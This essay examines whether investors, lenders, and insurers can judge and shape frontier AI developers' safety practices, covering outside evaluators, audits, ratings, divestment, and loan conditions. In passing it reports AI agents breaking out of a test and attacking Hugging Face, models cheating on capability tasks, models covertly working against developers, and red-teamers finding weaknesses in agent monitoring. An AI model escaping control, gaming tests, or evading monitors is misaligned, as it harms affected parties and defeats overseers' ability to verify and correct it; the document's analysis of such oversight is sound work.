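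TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, Altman questioned whether either company fully understood the other's safety practices and warned that competition could encourage too much risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* argues that Anthropic's success adds to the pressure on OpenAI to list quickly. When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, investors will be able to check what it did about safety in the meantime.

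## Can financiers judge frontier AI safety practices?

Investors who read Anthropic's prospectus learned about the dangers the company sees and some of the safeguards it uses, but they couldn't test those safeguards. To judge whether a developer's safety practices work, a financier needs evidence that developers rarely publish, and people who can interpret it.

### What a competent judgment needs

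A financier, or someone acting for it, would need access to unreleased models, including versions with safeguards removed. A bank that asks a public chatbot a dangerous question and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

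Test results are more useful when the developer explains how it got them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Even an honest report of success can be weak evidence. If testers try to defeat a safeguard 300 times and never succeed, it could still fail 1% of the time, by the usual standard of 95% confidence. If criminals made 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 could succeed, or more if they were more skilled than the testers.

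Outsiders know little about the security arrangements that determine how easily someone could steal or tamper with a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, doesn't assess how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely share this information.

Incident records should cover models that the developer uses only internally, and the reviewer should be able to question the staff involved. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Its specialists could also compare this evidence with METR's own tests. A bank's credit analysts would struggle to make that comparison even with the same documents.

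### What each financier can see

No public survey shows what financiers learn about AI safety, but their usual contracts and legal rights suggest the following.

| Financier | What it normally gets | What it would have to negotiate for |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in a listed developer | The prospectus, published test reports and incidents the company has disclosed | Nearly everything else |
| Private investor | Accounts, answers to questions before it signs, and sometimes a board seat | Full test results, incident records and access to unreleased models |
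| Underwriter | Records that support statements in the prospectus, and interviews with managers | Its own tests of the models and their safeguards |
| Lender to a developer | Accounts, forecasts and any reports the loan contract requires | Test results, security reviews and incident records |
| Lender to a data center | The lease, the tenant's credit information and reports on construction | Any information about the tenant's models |

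Underwriters probably see the most incident records because they are liable for the prospectus. But their work mostly ends with the share sale, while a lender may have money at risk for years.

Private access can also cause legal problems for investors who trade shares. In the United States, Regulation Fair Disclosure generally stops a listed company from giving important information to selected investors unless it publishes the information or those investors agree to keep it confidential. A fund that privately learned of a failed safety test and then sold its shares could face an insider trading case. Many funds would therefore find a published audit more useful than a private briefing.

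### What investors use now

In a June 2026 research note on Anthropic, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook scored the company 8.2 out of 10 for business quality and OpenAI 4.8. The score combines revenue quality (25%), capital efficiency, governance and lasting competitive advantage (20% each), and independence in computing supply (15%). None of these criteria assesses model safety. The governance criterion covers legal structure and founder control, but not whether anyone can stop a dangerous release.

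The same fact can raise a company's business score and give safety evaluators more to examine. Rolfes counts Anthropic's use of Claude for more than 80% of its production code as strong evidence that customers will find the product valuable. A safety evaluator would also ask who checks that code. In 2026, METR twice reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research.

Investor questionnaires come closer to addressing safety. The Australian fund manager Alphinity and the national science agency CSIRO published one in *The Intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024). Its ten governance indicators include board accountability, a public policy on responsible AI, staff awareness and a record of AI incidents. The questionnaire is for companies in any industry, so it doesn't cover how a developer would stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

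Public safety scorecards are more specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to assess 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is responsible for them. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company scores 0% on any criterion its framework doesn't mention.

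The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, uses a broader set of 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. This table compares the four sources' criteria.

| Source | Does a policy exist? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook's note | No question about safety policy | No question about safeguards |
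| Alphinity and CSIRO's questionnaire | Does the company have a public policy on responsible AI? | Has it had AI incidents? |
| SaferAI's ratings | Does the framework set measurable limits on risk? | Mostly outside a review of published frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Does the company publish its whistleblowing policy? | How do its models perform on safety tests and under attack? |

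The index assesses results more directly than the others do, but much of its evidence still comes from the developers. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The overall grade is the average of the grades in six areas, so a developer that raised its information-sharing grade from D to B would gain a third of a point overall, about the difference between a C and a C+, without making any model safer. One indicator also rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which an investor may not consider a safety practice.

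OpenAI led the index on risk assessment because it tested for a broad range of risks and used outside testers. The index covered evidence up to June 3, 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The grade could still have been fair, since a company can test for many dangers and run one of those tests badly, but an investor who relied on it would have had little warning of the attack.

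### How banks judge what they don't understand

Banks often finance things their staff can't inspect, such as power plants. They hire an independent engineer to do it, much as lenders that follow the Equator Principles use an environmental consultant. The engineer reviews the design and budget before the bank lends, confirms progress before each payout and observes the final tests. The borrower usually pays the fee, but the engineer works for the lenders.

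This works partly because engineering standards are settled. If a contract requires a data center to supply 100 megawatts to its computers for 72 hours without a fault, the engineer can watch it pass or fail. An AI evaluator would have to help decide what counts as a pass, and would need the developer's permission to run the test.

If a lender hired ten specialists for three months at $50,000 a month each, it would spend $1.5 million, or 0.015% of a $10 billion loan. Finding ten qualified people and getting them access to the developer would be much harder than paying them.

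### METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR is probably the best existing candidate for this role. It depends on donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, doesn't accept payment for evaluating companies' models, although developers give it free access to them. It still depends on developers' cooperation, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

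Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. Six METR employees have offices there and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it can't veto METR's findings.

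In an earlier review, METR (2026) used some non-public material to examine the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. A lender without METR's expertise might have accepted the survey.

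METR has also tested whether safeguards work. In 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

Staffing is a bigger limit. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it can't quickly hire enough people to serve every lender. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

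The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is another candidate and doesn't depend on developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute and its American counterpart found problems that developers fixed before release. In one case, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the British institute got an early version of a model to test for threats such as self-preservation. The evaluators could publish their results only after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

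The institute works for the British government, so a bank can't decide what it tests or demand a confidential report from it. It is also one of METR's funders, so a lender that consulted both would not get two fully independent opinions.

### The evaluators promised in 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

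*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that this falls well short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A lender would especially need that check if its loan required the developer to follow its own safety policy.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Employees may also hesitate to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two said they believed it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

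ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under September's White House accord. The accord's six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of each company's board should meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. The reported terms don't give investors or lenders a right to see the auditor's findings.

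Two states may make auditing more regular. Illinois is due to require audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California plans a registry of AI auditors. A legal requirement would make it harder for a developer to cancel an audit it disliked. A registry could help a bank find an auditor, but being listed wouldn't by itself prove that an auditor can test a frontier model or has enough access to one.

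Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full audit reports to boards and executives, sharing them with regulators in some cases, and publishing redacted versions. A financier would then get the redacted version unless its contract entitled it to more. A lender could ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and for a reliance letter in which the auditor accepts legal responsibility to the lender. Banks commonly get such letters from engineers, but a small nonprofit auditor might not be able to accept liability for a multibillion-dollar loan.

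Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted outside the intended boundaries during evaluations by two external testers. METR had two security incidents that year, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A lender that insisted on outside testing would need to check the tester's security.

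### What evaluators can't yet measure

Even an independent evaluator with good access can't answer every question. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is their near-term goal for leading developers. The top two aren't feasible yet, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI, so they could benefit if auditing grows, but here they are acknowledging a weakness in it.

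It has also been hard to build capability tests that keep up with the models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. A loan that required stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon passed 20 hours would therefore depend on a measurement that METR considers unreliable.

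METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model completes 45 of 100 equally long tasks honestly and cheats to pass another 20. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 45% of the time and the tasks are beyond its 50% time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds 65% of the time and the tasks are within that horizon. A contract that used this measurement would have to specify how to count cheating.

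OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as a common measure of capability, according to Asianet Newsable. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. Lenders might find it a convenient trigger for extra checks, but it doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards work.

Audits can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. So even a lender that required a new evaluation before each payout would need the system to be monitored between evaluations.

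### Why expert ratings disagree

Financiers may get conflicting opinions if several organizations rate AI safety, as happens with ESG ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six raters' ESG scores for 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means scores move together perfectly. Credit ratings from Moody's and S&P have a correlation above 0.9.

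To find the cause, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same subject differently, such as judging labor practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits. Another 38% came from covering different subjects, and only 6% from giving subjects different weights. They also found that raters who liked a company overall tended to score it better on individual subjects.

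AI safety ratings could easily have the same problem. One rater might judge incident reporting by reading a developer's policy, while another might count the incidents the developer has reported. They would still disagree even if both gave incident reporting a 10% weight in the total score. Raters would do better to agree on what evidence they need and how to collect it.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assesses safety frameworks, so agreement between their ratings on that subject would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. The institute also keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so an investor can't tell whether all seven experts gave a developer a C or whether they disagreed widely.

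### When the assessed company pays

An evaluator paid by the developer it assesses has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report cited by thezvi.

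An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more truthful. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit.

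The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging a model's safeguards. Lenders could still copy the arrangement by choosing the evaluator themselves, paying it from a shared fund and having a second evaluator repeat some of its tests. But a developer could influence the result by limiting what either evaluator saw.

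### Insurers as judges

Insurers might judge safety better than investors because they pay claims when they misjudge it. An insurer could inspect a developer before selling it a policy, charge less if its safeguards are good, and refuse to cover a dangerous model. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has combined inspection and insurance since 1866. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which ones were dangerous, but AI insurers have no record of catastrophes to learn from.

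Many insurers have responded by trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. These exclusions can apply to any business that uses AI, so financiers can learn little from them about whether one developer is more careful than another.

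Some specialists do sell AI insurance. In 2025, Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that cover certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer can price this risk by testing the tool, but a chatbot giving customers wrong answers is a very different problem from a model escaping its developer's control.

Policy limits also weaken an insurer's interest in how severe the worst disasters are. An insurer that sells a developer $300 million of cover pays the same amount whether an incident causes $300 million of damage or $500 billion, so it has little reason to reward safeguards that only make the largest disasters smaller. It would still value safeguards that made any incident less likely.

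Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could help insurers by giving them standardized data about developers. Insurers would then depend on the same small group of evaluators as lenders and investors. A lender could still require a developer to apply for catastrophe cover and share the insurer's reply. A refusal would be a useful warning if the insurer had examined that developer, but not if the insurer covers no AI developers.

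## Do conditions on capital change what companies do?

A financier with good evidence about a developer's safety practices can try to improve them by refusing to provide money, pressing for change as an owner, or writing conditions into a contract. Economists have mostly studied how these methods work on polluters, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI. The AI industry's record is short, and in its two best-known cases, both at OpenAI, investors were mainly protecting their returns.

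### Refusing to invest

When an investor sells a company's existing shares, another investor buys them and the company loses no money. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering its share price. If many investors refuse to hold the shares, the price has to fall far enough to attract other buyers, who expect a higher return. That expected return is the company's cost of capital. When it rises, the company raises less from each new share it sells, and fewer projects look worth funding.

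Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated the size of this effect with a simple formula:

Increase in cost of capital ≈ P × D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

| Term | Meaning | Value they used |
|---|---|---:|
| P | The extra yearly return investors expect from shares over a riskless asset | 6% |
| D | The shunned companies' share of the stock market's value | 27% |
| γ | The share of investors' money that refuses to hold them | 2% |
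| ρ | The correlation between returns on the shunned companies and on the rest | 0.93 |

The remaining investors must hold the shares that others refuse, so the effect grows faster than γ. The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is about 0.02 when investors with 2% of the money refuse the shares, 1 when those with 50% do, and 4 when those with 80% do. The last term is small when the two groups of shares rise and fall together, because investors can then swap one for the other without taking much more risk.

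With these values, the cost of capital rises by about 0.0045 percentage points (Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.0044). A company that raised $10 billion would pay about $450,000 more a year. If investors holding a third of the money refused, Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that the increase would be only 0.106 points, or $10.6 million a year. They argue that refusers would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that when companies joined a widely used index of socially responsible American shares, their share prices rose by only 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

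Other economists get a larger effect by treating index funds separately. Index funds don't buy extra shares when other investors sell, so a smaller group of active investors has to buy them all and wants a bigger discount. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, estimate that the most polluting companies' cost of capital rises by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points if few investors refuse to hold their shares and many are active, but by 0.18 to 0.24 points if many refuse and few are active. If 30% of investors refused, the increase would be 0.41 to 0.49 points. The estimates they review from real share returns vary even more, from a weak effect for the boycott of companies in apartheid South Africa to 2.5 points a year for alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares.

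To apply the same formula to AI, suppose that frontier developers make up 2% of the market, have a correlation of 0.5 with other shares, and are twice as volatile as the market. The full version of the formula multiplies the result by the square of relative volatility, which is four here. If investors with 10% of the money refused to hold these companies, their cost of capital would rise by 0.04 percentage points, or $4 million a year on $10 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. A company that expects to grow that fast is unlikely to cancel a model over an increase of 0.04 points, or even half a point.

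Refusing new loans can do more than selling old shares. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2022), Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks stopped lending to the coal industry, companies that had relied on them couldn't fully replace the money, so they borrowed less, and they were more likely to close plants. Berk and van Binsbergen expect refusal to fail when a project is profitable, since other investors will step in. The two views are compatible because many banks left coal at once and few others wanted to enter. But lenders and investors have been competing to finance AI.

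Berk and van Binsbergen think an investor can do more good by funding projects that would otherwise lose money. In AI, this might mean paying for safeguards that protect outsiders but bring the developer no extra customers.

### When expensive money makes conduct worse

Even if refusal did raise a developer's cost of capital, it might respond by becoming less careful. Suppose it can release a model now and earn $100 million in a year, or spend longer on safeguards and earn $125 million in three years because customers trust the model more. With a cost of capital of 10%, the quick release is worth $91 million today and the careful one $94 million. At 15%, they are worth $87 million and $82 million, so the developer would choose the quick release.

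*Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that when capital became more expensive, companies with high emissions polluted more per dollar of revenue. This is probably because cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later. Companies with low emissions, such as insurers, hardly changed because they have little pollution to cut.

The increase in emissions was modest in ordinary conditions. In an earlier draft, a rise of one percentage point in a heavy polluter's cost of capital was associated with 6.3 more tons of greenhouse gases per million dollars of revenue, about 0.5% of the roughly 1,300 tons such companies emitted. Signs of financial distress were associated with larger increases, of about 25 to 50 tons per million.

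These figures measure emissions relative to revenue, and a company that shrinks can emit less in total even as its emissions per dollar of revenue rise. Hartzmark and Shue also caution that other effects could outweigh the one they found. But their result is a particular problem for lenders who want to influence AI developers. Lenders have the most power over a developer that is short of cash, and that developer is also the most likely to cut safety testing if capital becomes more expensive.

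### Voting instead of selling

Shareholders who keep their shares can vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling in a model where a company can pay to prevent harm to other people. Each shareholder weighs the benefit to society, multiplied by how much they care about others, against their own loss.

For example, a safeguard might cost a developer $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm, so society gains $2 billion. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000 if it adopted the safeguard. If she cares about other people's gains only a thousandth as much as her own, she values the $2 billion gain at $2 million, so she votes in favor. A founder who cares about others as much as she does also values it at $2 million, but he owns 2% of the company and would lose $20 million, so he votes against.

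In this model, voting leads to the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about others. Selling shares does less because it lowers the price, which attracts buyers who don't care about others. If most investors are purely selfish, the rest would lose every vote and could have more effect by selling.

The model assumes that votes are binding, but most American shareholder proposals are advisory. Broccardo and colleagues also acknowledge that voting can't work if one person holds a majority of the votes or the company is private. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority at Meta, and OpenAI is private. At Alphabet and Anthropic no one person has a majority, but the founders together do, which has much the same effect when they agree. In the model, small diversified shareholders have the best incentives to vote for safety, but at these companies they can't win a vote.

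Owners may influence managers without outvoting them. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. These companies didn't face more shareholder proposals or more votes against their directors, so managers may have tried to please the owners, though private talks could also explain the result. If owners do have this influence, a fund loses it by selling its shares.

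### How often private talks succeed

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, is the best-known study of private talks between investors and companies. It uses the records of one large asset manager that contacted 613 listed American companies between 1999 and 2009. The records cover 2,152 sequences, each a series of contacts with one company about one subject. The researchers counted a sequence as successful if the company made the changes the manager had asked for.

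By this standard, 18% of the sequences succeeded. The rate was 24% for corporate governance but only 13% for environmental and social subjects, which also took more contacts. Success took almost a year and a half on average. On environmental and social subjects, the manager succeeded more often when it worked with other investors, and when the company cared about its reputation and could afford to change.

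The 13% success rate may overstate the manager's influence because there is no comparison with similar companies that nobody contacted. Even at that rate, an investor that asked six frontier developers to change their safety practices would persuade fewer than one on average.

Dimson, Karakaş and Li later studied investors who approach companies together through an international network (*Coordinated Engagements*, 2026). An early draft counted 42% of 1,671 engagement sequences as successful. Cooperation may explain part of the higher success rate, but the two studies covered different investors, companies and requests.

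The delay matters more for AI developers, who may release several models in the year and a half that a successful sequence took on average, than it did for most of these companies. Investors would do better to ask for a lasting rule, such as outside testing before every major release, than for changes to a particular model.

### Loans with sustainability targets

Sustainability-linked loans are the closest existing test of a safety condition, and the results are discouraging. In *Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans?* (2023), Kai Du, Jarrad Harford and David Shin compared these loans with ordinary ones and found no clear improvement in borrowers' environmental and social performance afterwards. In *ESG Lending* (2022), Sehoon Kim, Nitish Kumar, Jongsub Lee and Junho Oh found that performance tended to worsen after loans that disclosed little about their terms. Both studies relied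 largely on general ESG scores, which could miss progress on a loan's specific target.

Weak targets are one likely reason. Many loan targets are private, so the best estimate of how demanding they are comes from similar bonds. *Pricing of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) estimates that issuers had only a 14% to 39% chance of missing their targets. In 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, warned of unambitious targets and weak incentives in the loan market. It also warned of conflicts of interest, because bankers can benefit from arranging as many of these loans as possible.

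The interest adjustment is also small, often less than a tenth of a percentage point. The draft clause for AI developers uses a larger step of a quarter point, but even that could easily cost a developer less than delaying a model by a week. A step of that size also doesn't guarantee that a company will meet its target. The Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 emissions target after burning more coal during Europe's energy crisis, and had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on several bonds.

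Lenders can change borrowers' behavior when they can threaten to demand immediate repayment. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts compared companies that had narrowly breached a financial covenant, which gave lenders this power, with companies that had narrowly complied. Investment fell sharply after a breach. Because the two groups had similar finances, this is good evidence that the breach itself caused the drop. But those lenders were protecting their own money, and an accountant could check whether the company had complied.

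Banks seem less willing to use their power over borrowers for other people's benefit than for their own. Gu, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Emissions and Credit Allocation*, found no evidence that banks steered borrowers toward cleaner production. Banks in Denmark did lend more to cleaner companies, but largely because those companies were growing.

Making lenders liable for harm may change this. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2026) found that lenders offered worse loan prices when they had a higher risk of liability for borrowers' pollution. They may also have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers. A lender to an AI developer doesn't normally have to compensate the victims of a cyberattack, so it has less reason to insist on a demanding safety condition.

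### SoftBank's condition and Altman's return

OpenAI has already met a strict condition from an investor. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion first and $30 billion at the end of the year. According to SoftBank's announcement, the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't complete a corporate restructuring by December 31. At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled its business, and investors' profits were capped. The restructuring would give investors ordinary shares with no cap on profits.

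OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest of its money by the end of the year. The condition had a deadline, a result anyone could verify and a $20 billion penalty, and a safety condition could have all three. But OpenAI had already announced its plan to restructure in December 2024, so the condition probably made the plan harder to abandon rather than getting OpenAI to do something it didn't want to do.

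SoftBank's condition also supported investors' claim on future profits. The safety terms came instead from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a proposal to end the nonprofit's control. The final agreement also let the nonprofit's safety committee stop the release of a model.

Investors showed in November 2023 that they could influence OpenAI without formal power over its board. The directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Other investors pressed for his return, and some explored suing the board.

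More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. Many employees had money at stake, because Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The investors had influence partly because the staff wanted the same outcome. Microsoft also made the employees' threat believable by offering them jobs, which an ordinary shareholder could not have done.

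It is less clear that investors defeated a safety decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Whatever the directors' reasons, the dispute weakened the idea that OpenAI's nonprofit board could overrule investors and staff when it thought the company's mission required it.

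### Replacing a demanding financier

A developer that already has enough money can ignore a financier's conditions. Anthropic's business brought in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi, and the company held $237.2 billion after its share offering. So no single lender is likely to have much power over Anthropic soon.

Demand for Anthropic's shares also limited what any group of investors could ask for. Investors ordered roughly $500 billion of shares in an $81.3 billion offering. If the investors who placed 80% of those orders had refused to buy without a safety condition, the remaining orders would still have totaled about $100 billion. Even if real demand was only half the amount ordered, about two-thirds of it would have had to disappear before Anthropic failed to sell all the shares at that price.

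OpenAI may be easier to influence, since by early November it had raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion or more it wanted. An investor that offered several billion dollars in return for regular outside audits would have had more bargaining power there than at Anthropic, but would still have had to compete with investors who set no such conditions.

Sovereign wealth funds are another alternative. In a July 2025 message to staff that *Wired* obtained, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states, despite his unease about enriching authoritarian governments. He thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September. Amodei also worried that the prospect of future investment could give these funds some influence even without formal rights. A lender or investor that cares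 about safety could use the same influence, but only if Anthropic expected to need its money again.

Cloud companies and chip makers are harder to replace than banks because they provide computing power as well as money. A developer that lost a large supplier might be unable to train its next model on time, however much cash it had. But suppliers depend on developers too. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the computing power. Either company would risk losing much of that income if it cut Anthropic off over a safety breach.

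### How far the evidence from polluters applies

Carbon emissions are much easier to measure than AI safety. Lenders and borrowers can agree on how many tons a power plant emits, yet they still often choose easy targets. An AI developer could more easily propose a target that sounds demanding but has little to do with how dangerous its models are, such as publishing a certain number of test results. Safety-linked loans may therefore work less well than sustainability-linked loans have.

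The research on polluters also averages across hundreds of companies, most of which don't have a founder with a majority of the votes. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a handful of people control several of those companies. If those people already want to be careful, a modest condition might help them resist pressure from rivals. If they don't, the average response of American companies to polite requests is a poor guide to what these people will do.

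AI developers could be more sensitive to financiers than established polluters are, because they need new money. An oil company can often pay for projects from its own income, while many AI data centers can't go ahead without new loans. In Abilene, lenders who wouldn't accept Oracle as a tenant changed who got the building but couldn't stop the project. Lenders could stop an unsafe developer from building only if enough of them refused it at the same time and it lacked the cash to build without them.
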